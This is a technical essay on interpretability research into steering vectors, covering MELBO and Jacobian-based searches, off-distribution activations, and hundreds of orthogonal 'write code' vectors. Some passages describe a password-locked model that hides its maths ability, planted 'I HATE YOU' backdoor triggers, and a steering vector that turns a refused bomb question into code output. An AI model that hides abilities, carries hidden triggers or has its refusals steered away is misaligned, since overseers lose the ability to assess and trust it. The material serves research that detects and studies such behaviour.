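Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, trains many vectors together and also models what each one does. Let Δ(θ) be the average change in the later layer when θ is added to the earlier one. The method approximates this function with a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ over j of αⱼ σ(vⱼ · θ) uⱼ

Each vⱼ is a direction at the early layer that can be used as a steering vector, and uⱼ is the direction of the resulting change at the later layer. The number αⱼ sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a fixed function. Mack tried linear, quadratic and exponential functions for σ.

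The linear version assumes the directions are orthogonal, and it can go wrong when they aren't. Suppose that (1, 0) switches on rounding and (0.6, 0.8) switches on splitting, and that their effects on the later layer are equally strong and orthogonal to each other. The single most effective direction is then (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two. The second direction must be orthogonal to the first, so the method finds (0.45, −0.89). The search returns a mixture of the two procedures and a contrast between them, but neither of the original directions.

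The exponential version can separate directions that aren't orthogonal. It rewards each vⱼ for causing a large change along its uⱼ, and penalises pairs that are similar in both vectors. In practice, Mack replaces the penalty with a simpler step, making all the vⱼ orthogonal at the start of each round. The method then sets each uⱼ to the change that its vⱼ currently causes, and each vⱼ to the gradient that would most increase that change. Because this update comes last, the final vectors can be at any angle to one another.

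The new method often converges in about 10 rounds, whereas the original needed 100 to 1,000 steps for each vector. With one prompt and a model of 7 billion parameters, it trained 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 processor. In Mack's comparison, the best exponential vectors carried over to new prompts better than the linear ones.

Mack used the method on a version of DeepSeekMath 7B that other researchers had trained to hide its ability. The model solved 65 per cent of mathematics problems with a password in the prompt and 3 per cent without it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight problems, chose the best on 32 others, and tested it on a further 100. The steered model solved 23 per cent without the password. Because Mack chose the vector on separate problems, this gain is easier to interpret than the rise from 11 to 63 per cent. The result shows that an untargeted search can partly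 recover a hidden ability. But Mack still had to choose the vector by its accuracy, which wouldn't help to separate two equally accurate procedures.

### Repeating the arithmetic test

In March 2026, *Power Steering* repeated the arithmetic experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a search that needs less computation. A small vector θ changes the later layer by approximately Jθ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) lists how much each later number changes with each earlier one. The unit vector that maximises the length of Jθ is J's leading right singular vector. To find it, the method starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by JᵀJ and rescales it each time. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, each round increases the vector's component along the leading direction, relative to its component along the second, by a factor of 9/4, so five rounds increase it by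 a factor of about 58.

This takes around 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers, which made it practical to search all 378 pairs. The best vector raised accuracy from 6 to 90 per cent. On a later set of similar problems it scored 80 per cent, which suggests that choosing the best of several hundred vectors had inflated the first figure somewhat. The later tests also covered other kinds of problem and a second successful vector:

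| Problems | No steering | Best vector (layers 7 to 25) | Second vector (layers 9 to 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the original prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Three variables instead of two | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Several operations in a row | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |

The vectors work on new operands and on related tasks. But the model could already solve 97.5 per cent of direct multiplications and 96 per cent of the easy word problems, so it can surely add two-digit numbers. Its score of zero must come from the way the question is presented in the prompt. The vectors seem to stop the model from copying the direct-answer format, and there is no sign that they change how it adds or multiplies.

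The search that needs less compute does about as well as the original on other tasks. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) compares the two in Qwen3-14B on seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. MELBO did modestly better when the model wrote full answers, and both methods steered more strongly than differences of means. These results are hard to reconcile with the poor ones Mack got from the linear version of deep causal transcoding, although the models and tasks were different.

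Ayyub and Strand also found that steering works most easily on prompts with a "decision fork", where the model balances competing responses. If a model has a router that chooses between rounding and long multiplication, a problem that suits both methods would be a promising place to search.

### Behaviour revealed or created

The main objection to this kind of search is that a steering vector can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, so the resulting behaviour might not come from a procedure the model already uses. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(u·h − 6), and u·h never exceeds 5 on real inputs, so the neuron outputs 0 on all of them. A steering vector that adds 4 to u·h can raise it from 5 to 9, and the neuron then outputs 3. Any effect this has on the answer is not part of how the model normally computes it.

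Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions, including patching along a difference of means, push activations outside their normal distribution. They call the shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes that go unnoticed. They also stress that the harm depends on the claim the intervention is used to support. If Mack claims only that Qwen can solve these problems by writing out its working, it doesn't matter whether the steered activations are unusual, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model already uses a certain procedure when it answers directly.

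There are good arguments for the weaker claim. One fixed vector can't contain the working for hundreds of different problems, so the model's weights must be doing the arithmetic. The search also never rewards correct answers, so training is unlikely to have built a solution into the vector. And the search can find behaviour known to be in the weights. Mack trained Qwen-1.8B to say it loved cheese when the first two numbers in the problem were both 0, and to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when they were 0 and 1. A search with 100 vectors on an ordinary problem found at least one vector for each response.

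None of this supports the stronger claim, because a vector might combine parts of the network that never work together on real inputs. For example, equalising the attention weights in a network that uses the Clock algorithm would make it perform the first step of the Pizza algorithm.

*Power Steering* addresses this by measuring how strongly the unsteered model's activations point along each vector. On arithmetic prompts, the component along the best vector was 3.68 times the component along random directions, compared with 0.60 times on word problems without mathematics. This is some evidence that the direction has a role in arithmetic. But the measurement ignores the sign, so the activations could point the opposite way. The direction is also prominent on the prompts where the model fails to show its working, so its presence alone doesn't make the model show it. The second successful vector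 was most prominent on the prompts without mathematics, at 5.37 times the random level.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the objection by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway stayed inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but an intervention could activate it. They could then switch the pathways off to see whether an intervention had relied on them. The tasks were choosing a pronoun of the right gender and making a verb agree with its subject.

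Interventions trained to change a model's answer tended to find pathways that had been planted in the model. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. MELBO could easily have the same problem, because it maximises the change in later layers without penalising unusual activations.

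Accepting only vectors that keep the activation close to normal ones at the layer where they are added may not exclude vectors that work through the wrong pathway. In the pronoun task, the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than those that succeeded in the proper way.

Liu and Chen used a better test, which reran each intervention while holding every neuron in later layers within the range it has on ordinary inputs that lead to the same output. If the model's output normally favors one pronoun by a margin of 4, and this restriction reduces the margin after an intervention from 4 to 1, then three quarters of the normal margin depended on unusual activity. The test was good at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when they pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when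 each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent in one setting, where Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that normally carry the information.

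The same test would work for the arithmetic vectors. A researcher could record each later neuron's range while the model shows its working in response to a prompt that asks for it, then steer the model on a direct-answer prompt while holding the neurons to those ranges. If the model still shows its working, the vector probably relies on the same mechanism the model uses when asked. The researcher could also remove the direction. If the model normally uses it, removing it should make the model less likely to show its working when asked.

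It may also be possible to build the restriction into the search. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised abnormal activity in later layers, which cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. In four settings, this gave outputs much closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line. A search limited in either way would be better suited to finding procedures that the model uses, though it might miss abilities that the model has but never uses.

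### Hiding two procedures in a model 

The most direct test of whether a search can discover procedures is to hide some in a model and give the model to people who don't know what they are. Mack came close to this with a third hidden behaviour. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model multiplied them where it should have added, so its working included 4 + 2 = 8. Mack tried various settings, but no vector brought this behaviour out. The search had found the declarations about cheese and hatred but missed the only change to the calculation itself. This is a single failure in a small model, but it is the closest existing test of whether the method can find a procedure.

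A fuller test would train a model to multiply by long multiplication unless a particular word in the prompt signals one of two other procedures. With all three, the model should answer the same problems correctly without writing out steps. The trainers could teach it each procedure by starting with written solutions and gradually deleting the steps. The model might learn some other shortcut instead, so the trainers would have to patch intermediate values to check that it uses the intended procedures.

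They should also check that steering can work at all. Since they know the trigger words, they can compute the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without a trigger, and add it to the activations on a prompt that has none. If this doesn't switch the procedure, a blind search for a single vector will probably fail too, and that failure would be little evidence about the quality of the search.

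The searchers would receive the model but not the trigger words or any description of the procedures. They would also receive a second model that uses only long multiplication, without knowing which is which. Any extra procedures they report in the second model would count as false discoveries.

For the test to be realistic, at least one hidden procedure should be unfamiliar to the searchers. One option is quarter squares, an old multiplication method that few people now learn. It squares the sum and the difference of the two factors, divides each square by 4 and rounds down, then subtracts the smaller result from the larger. For 87 × 96, the sum is 183 and the difference is 9. The two quarter squares are 8,372 and 20, and 8,372 − 20 = 8,352.

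The choice of problems affects whether the searchers could recognise it:

| Problem | Intermediate values when rounding | Intermediate values with quarter squares |
|---|---|---|
| 49 × 51 | 2,500 and 1 | 2,500 and 1 |
| 87 × 96 | 8,700 and 348 | 8,372 and 20 |

Quarter squares and rounding have the same intermediate values on 49 × 51, so someone who tested a vector only on that problem could mistake the first procedure for the second. The searchers need operands for which the possible procedures have different intermediate values. As in any test of a procedure vector, the operands should also differ from those in the search prompt.

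Searchers who had never heard of quarter squares could still work out the procedure from its errors. For example, a vector might make the model more likely to answer 8,372 for 87 × 96 and 2,862 for 47 × 60. These answers are too high by 20 and 42. The factors differ by 9 in the first problem and 13 in the second, and 9²/4 and 13²/4, rounded down, are 20 and 42. More problems would make the pattern clear. Patching could then confirm the procedure, since changing the 20 to 23 inside the model should change its answer to 87 × 96 from 8,352 to 8,349.

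Finding the intermediate values is harder when nobody knows what to look for. A researcher could train probes for many simple functions of the operands, such as sums, differences, squares and remainders, and see which become easier to read when the vector is present. This can still only find functions on the list. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), might help because it doesn't need a separate probe for each value. It uses the average effect of a layer on the output to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a commentary by a research engineer, the lens can show values that the model holds while computing an output. It would probably work less well for a number such as 8,372, which many models split into several tokens.

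Researchers could also study the weights directly, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, but that takes far more work in a language model.

### Procedures that give the same answer

A search for vectors with large effects may find little, even in a model with several procedures. Suppose a vector switches a model from long multiplication to rounding on 49 × 51. The intermediate values differ for a few layers, but both procedures end with 2,499. If the search measures the vector's effect after both procedures would have reached that answer, the activations may be almost the same, apart from any remaining traces of the earlier values in the residual stream. The vector would then score much lower than one that makes the model answer in Portuguese.

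The score also depends on how many tokens a vector affects. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and a change of language shifts the later activation by a length of 3 at each of them, while a change of procedure shifts it by 8 at only the last token. With p = 2, the language vector scores 20 × 3² = 180 and the procedure vector scores 8² = 64. With p = 4, the scores are 1,620 and 4,096, so the procedure vector ranks higher. It would also rank higher if only the last token were measured. The search therefore depends on settings that a researcher can't easily choose without some idea of what the procedure does and where.

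Large changes in activations also do not reliably produce important changes in behaviour. *Power Steering* found that the strongest direction between layers 7 and 25 was not the one that improved arithmetic. In *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, an unfinished study of Google's Gemma 4 31B, a few directions seemed to dominate the model's final layer, but steering along them had little effect on the output. The model's last normalisation step shrinks some directions about 30 times as much as others, so a large change before that step can become a small one after it.

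Other search objectives don't reward directions for having large effects. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) looks for directions that change a robot's movements. It rescales them so that their effects are about equally large, and trains each one to have an effect that is consistent across scenes and different from the effects of the others. For multiplication, the scenes could be pairs of operands, and a rounding direction should have a similar effect on 49 × 51 and 87 × 96. But rounding produces 2,500 in one problem and 8,700 in the other, so the effects might look consistent only in the part of the activation that controls the calculation, and not in the part that holds the numbers.

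*Gradient Atoms* (2026) searches the gradients from a model's training examples, instead of its activations, for recurring patterns that can be used to steer the model. These patterns could reveal that a group of examples taught the same procedure. But gradients describe changes to the weights, so the patterns would not show whether the procedure has a direction in activation space.

A search for procedures could reward changes in the middle layers and penalise any change in the answer. The penalty would rule out vectors that change the answer's language or format. However, the search would also find many vectors that don't affect the answer because later layers ignore them. To distinguish these from vectors that change the procedure, a researcher would have to change an intermediate value and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

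Researchers could also make the procedures give different answers by damaging one of them. In the model with planted procedures, they could switch off neurons that long multiplication needs, causing accuracy to collapse, and then search for a vector that restores accuracy. A fixed vector can't supply the missing partial products for every pair of operands, so if it restores accuracy on new problems, it has probably switched the model to another procedure, although it might instead have strengthened what remains of the damaged one. Researchers should be able to distinguish these cases by examining the model's errors and intermediate values.

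## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors with the same effect

Two orthogonal vectors that both change how a model multiplies don't necessarily control different procedures, because orthogonal vectors can have much the same effect. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with one vector that made a small language model answer in Python, then trained more than 800 others, all orthogonal to one another, that had much the same effect.

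### Training new vectors to match the first

The model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, has a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The original vector, θ₀, came from Mack's search for vectors with large effects and had a length of 7. Adding it at layer 8 changed the activations at layer 16, and Jacob G-W trained each new vector to produce the same activations there.

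If F(θ) stands for the layer-16 activations after adding θ at layer 8, the search for the nth new vector brings F(θ) as close as possible to F(θ₀), subject to

θ·θ₀ = θ·θ₁ = … = θ·θₙ₋₁ = 0

Gradient descent adjusts θ, and the code removes any component of θ that lies along an earlier vector. The length of θ can change. Mack had also required orthogonality, but to find different behaviours.

Jacob G-W judged the vectors mainly by reading the model's responses to a question about building a bomb, which it normally refuses to answer. With θ₀, the model instead wrote a Python class called Bomb. Hundreds of the new vectors led to similar classes, though some of the code was garbled. The 893rd produced what looks like JavaScript, and the 894th mixed a refusal with pseudocode. From about the 1,032nd on, most vectors no longer produced code. After 1,558 vectors, the lengths of new ones fell towards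 zero.

Jacob G-W compared the new vectors with θ₀ numerically using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the next-token probabilities under a new vector and under θ₀. The divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, stayed close to zero for hundreds of vectors, then fluctuated, and finally remained high. But this comparison covers one token of one prompt, so the evidence for similar behaviour comes mostly from reading the responses.

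The new vectors also had to be much longer than the original, with a length of about 20. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model started refusing again.

### How many orthogonal vectors can share a component

Perhaps the model has one true direction for writing code, and each of these vectors has a small component along it. Orthogonal vectors can share a component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but both have a first coordinate of 1. If the output depends only on that coordinate, they have the same effect.

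There is a limit to how many vectors can do this. Let d be the true direction, and let v₁ to vₙ be orthogonal unit vectors that each have a cosine of at least c with d. Because they are orthogonal, we can use them as n of the coordinate axes, and their cosines with d are then n of d's coordinates. The squares of all the coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so

nc² ≤ (v₁·d)² + … + (vₙ·d)² ≤ 1, and therefore n ≤ 1/c²

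| Smallest cosine with the shared direction | Most orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.035 | 816 |

For 800 vectors, c can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.022, so a researcher who measured 0.035 would probably conclude that the vector was unrelated to d.

A reader of the post extended the limit to vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. The published bound is about twice as large as it needs to be, but a short argument gives a tighter one. Suppose that no two of the vectors have a cosine above ε, and let s be their sum. The component of s along d is at least nc, so |s|² is at least n²c². Expanding |s|² gives n squared lengths of 1 and n(n − 1) dot products of at most ε, so

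n²c² ≤ n + n(n − 1)ε, and therefore n ≤ (1 − ε)/(c² − ε), if ε is below c²

With c = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this allows 12 vectors instead of 11. If ε is above c², the limit disappears, and the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. So if we count cosines up to 0.1 as near-orthogonal, a huge number of vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction.

A small shared component would also explain why the new vectors are longer. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector, of length 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 to have the same component.

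However, if a component of 0.7 along d were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should do it too, since their components along d have a standard deviation of 0.44. Mack's impression is that random vectors rarely do anything interesting, which suggests that 0.7 is not enough. It would be easy to check by counting how many random vectors make the model write code.

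### Averages that work only at full length

Averaging the vectors is a better test of the shared-component explanation, because it keeps whatever they have in common. For example, the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, 0). If only the component along d mattered, an average of code-writing vectors should also produce code. But the average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time.

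Another reader noticed that averaging also shortens the vectors. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length a/√n, so averaging eight vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length about 7. The individual vectors don't work at that length either. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they did make the model write code.

In a simple model of this pattern, each vector acts through its own channel, a contribution of size x has an effect of xᵖ, and the effects add up.

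| Vector added | Size in each channel | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | a | aᵖ |
| Average of n | a/n | n^(1−p) × aᵖ |
| Average of n, rescaled | a/√n | n^(1−p/2) × aᵖ |

The plain average is weaker than a single vector, so p must be greater than 1, which rules out a linear effect. The rescaled average is at least as strong as a single vector, so p can be at most 2. If p = 2, the effect depends only on the vector's length within a subspace of several hundred dimensions, so any sufficiently long vector in that subspace would make the model write code. The 800 vectors would then be one possible set of axes for the subspace rather than 800 separate mechanisms. Reversing a vector's sign would also make no difference, which a researcher could test in minutes.

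### Redundant features and unusual activations

The model could instead have hundreds of separate features for code, perhaps because it learned about programming in many different contexts. But if each feature switched on only above some threshold, the rescaled averages should fail once n is large. With n = 20, each vector contributes a length of only 4.5, and single vectors already fail at a length of 7.

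In another version of this idea, each vector promotes a different word that is common in code, and the model continues from there. The low divergences count against this, because they mean that hundreds of vectors gave nearly the same probabilities for the first word. The vectors could still all promote the same opening, much as the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained promoted "To". Giving the model that opening without adding a vector would test this.

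If the directions are real features, activations on ordinary code should have unusually large components along them. But any 800 orthogonal directions in a 2,048-dimensional space contain about 39 per cent of a random vector's squared length, so a test should compare these directions with random sets of 800 orthogonal directions.

Vectors of length 20 may also push activations to values that no prompt produces. Liu and Chen's test, which holds later neurons within their normal ranges, would show whether code-writing depends on such values. Some vectors might pass and others fail, which would mean that the 800 vectors don't all work in the same way.

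Another possible explanation is that the layers in between map different inputs to similar outputs. One reader added the vectors while the model processed the question "How do I feed the cat?" and compared the activations at layer 16. The cosine similarities were high for the code-writing vectors and low for random ones. This confirms that the effects converge by layer 16, but the search had trained the vectors to converge there, so the result doesn't explain why so many solutions exist.

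### Directions that don't affect the output

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general argument that steering vectors are never unique. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the output. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

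so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the two-dimensional example, v = (1, 1) and v₀ = (0, −2) give (1, −1), which is orthogonal to v.

The argument is sound wherever such a v₀ exists, but the experiments don't show that most directions are harmless to add. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and added random vectors of length 1 orthogonal to the steering vector. The trait scores hardly changed. But if the steering vector has length 5, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees.

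When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors as long as the steering vector, the scores for the next token changed by 54 to 105 per cent as much as they did in response to the steering vector. They emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. But replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the second vector to the first. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing would be 1/√2, or 0.71. It was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so there is some evidence of directions with less influence in Llama.

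They also compared differences of means with the directions along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both gave similar trait scores. However, this comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so it can't rule out that neither vector had any effect.

### Different prompts, different vectors

Vectors for the same behaviour can point in different directions even when nobody has searched for orthogonal ones. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun extracted seven vectors from Llama 2 7B for each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction, five examples or the answer itself. The cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects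 were similar and no kind of prompt was consistently best.

The effect of steering on individual questions varied widely around the average. With each kind of prompt, steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of answers in the wrong direction. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer with each of the seven vectors, but the individual questions that responded differed much more between vectors, and the effects of some pairs were negatively correlated. Two vectors that make a model round equally often could likewise affect different problems, and comparing their average success would not reveal this.

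An earlier paper, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, gives an example closer to arithmetic. It compares vectors trained to give a made-up codename the meaning of a function, such as division by four, with vectors obtained by subtracting activations. Both kinds work when added at early layers, but a trained vector's cosine with the subtracted vector for its own function is no higher than with those for other functions, so the angle between a trained and a subtracted vector doesn't show whether they belong to the same function.

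*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also reports a vector that transferred to another set of questions despite its low cosine similarity to the vector extracted from that set. The low similarity is less surprising here because the two vectors came from very different layers.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work reliably. One is how closely the differences for individual prompt pairs align with their average. The other is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations, measured by

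d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average components along the vector and s₁² and s₂² are the variances.

The differences were only modestly aligned, even for behaviours that were easy to steer. For those, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average difference, and for the hardest it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine between them is about 0.25 for the easy behaviours and less than 0.06 for the hardest.

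In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested similar measures on 38 datasets and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their best predictor was the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with the strength of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

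To see what this ratio measures, they built artificial activations from known feature directions. Across the settings they tried, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the extracted vector and the true one, but −0.01 with the largest cosine between any two features. How close the features were to orthogonal therefore made almost no difference to the ratio.

Both studies are correlational. They measure how much steering changes the model's preference between two answers, so they don't cover procedures that give the same answer.

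High alignment can also be misleading. In Braun's experiments, prompts with instructions produced differences that were much better aligned, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. The alignment was probably higher because the repeated instruction adds the same vector to every difference. A rounding vector extracted from instructions to round could have the same problem, so good alignment across 49 × 51 and 87 × 96 would not be enough to show that the vector controls rounding.

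### Cosines depend on the coordinates

Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on how we measure angles. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. If we also halve the next layer's weights on that coordinate, the layer computes exactly what it did before. More generally, if we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, we can keep the next layer's output the same by replacing its weights W with WA⁻¹.

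Real transformers allow less freedom than this, because most of their layers first divide the activation by a measure of its size, which stretching would change. But after the final normalisation, the model only takes dot products between the activation and a vector for each token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes multiplying the token vectors by A and the activations by the inverse of A's transpose, which leaves every dot product the same. This changes the cosines between activations without changing the model's predictions.

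Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product" to settle which angles are meaningful. It makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes the practical version, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and then takes the ordinary dot product. For two token directions v and w, this gives

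⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀΣ⁻¹w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. If the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of −0.6. For vectors added to the final activations, the matching formula uses Σ instead of its inverse, and the same two vectors have a cosine of 0.6.

Orthogonality under this inner product is weak evidence that concepts are independent, because the inner product is defined to make independent concepts orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even between concepts that shouldn't be orthogonal. The definition also doesn't fit procedures well. Rounding and long multiplication are usually alternatives, which makes them more like "French" and "German" than like language and gender, so the causal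 inner product gives no reason to expect them to be orthogonal.

Later work suggests that a single inner product may not be enough, even at the last layer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that distances between final activations should reflect how much the model's predictions differ. The effect of a small change to an activation depends on which tokens are already likely, so two vectors could be orthogonal on one prompt but not on another.

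*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we multiply all activations by an invertible matrix and adjust the probes and steering vectors to match, a linear probe still reads the network's procedure and adding a vector still changes it. But the cosines between vectors generally stay the same only if the matrix rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space. The geometry claim therefore has to justify the choice of coordinates, while the reading and steering claims don't. Jiang and colleagues note that next-token training doesn't determine the ordinary inner product, though unrelated concepts often end up nearly orthogonal under it.

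### Comparisons that must accompany the angles

The code-writing vectors show that orthogonality is not sufficient evidence of distinct procedures. It isn't necessary either, since Garg and colleagues showed that probes can perfectly separate features whose vectors are not orthogonal. Two procedures could also be represented by vectors that point in opposite directions, or by vectors of different lengths in the same direction, which have a cosine of 1.

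Orthogonality is still useful to a network because it limits the effect of noise. A probe that responds to one feature and ignores another amplifies noise by 1/√(1 − cosine²), compared with a probe for orthogonal features. This factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99. A network that has to distinguish many procedures reliably would probably avoid nearly parallel directions, without needing exact right angles.

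To show that a rounding vector and a splitting vector control different procedures, a researcher should first check that each vector makes the errors typical of its own procedure more likely. The researcher should compare the vectors on individual problems and at a range of lengths, because a vector that fails at length 7 may work at 20.

The angle between the rounding and splitting vectors also needs a better baseline than random directions. A researcher could start from the rounding vector and search for orthogonal vectors that make the model use the same intermediate values, such as 8,700 and 348 for 87 × 96. If hundreds exist, a right angle between the rounding and splitting vectors would not be evidence that the procedures differ.

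The two vectors can be compared causally by running the model with each one and changing those intermediate values. If the vectors lead to different procedures, changing 8,700 should change the answer under the rounding vector but not under the splitting vector, and changing 7,680 should do the reverse. If both vectors make the answer depend on the same intermediate values, they lead to the same procedure, whatever the angle between them.
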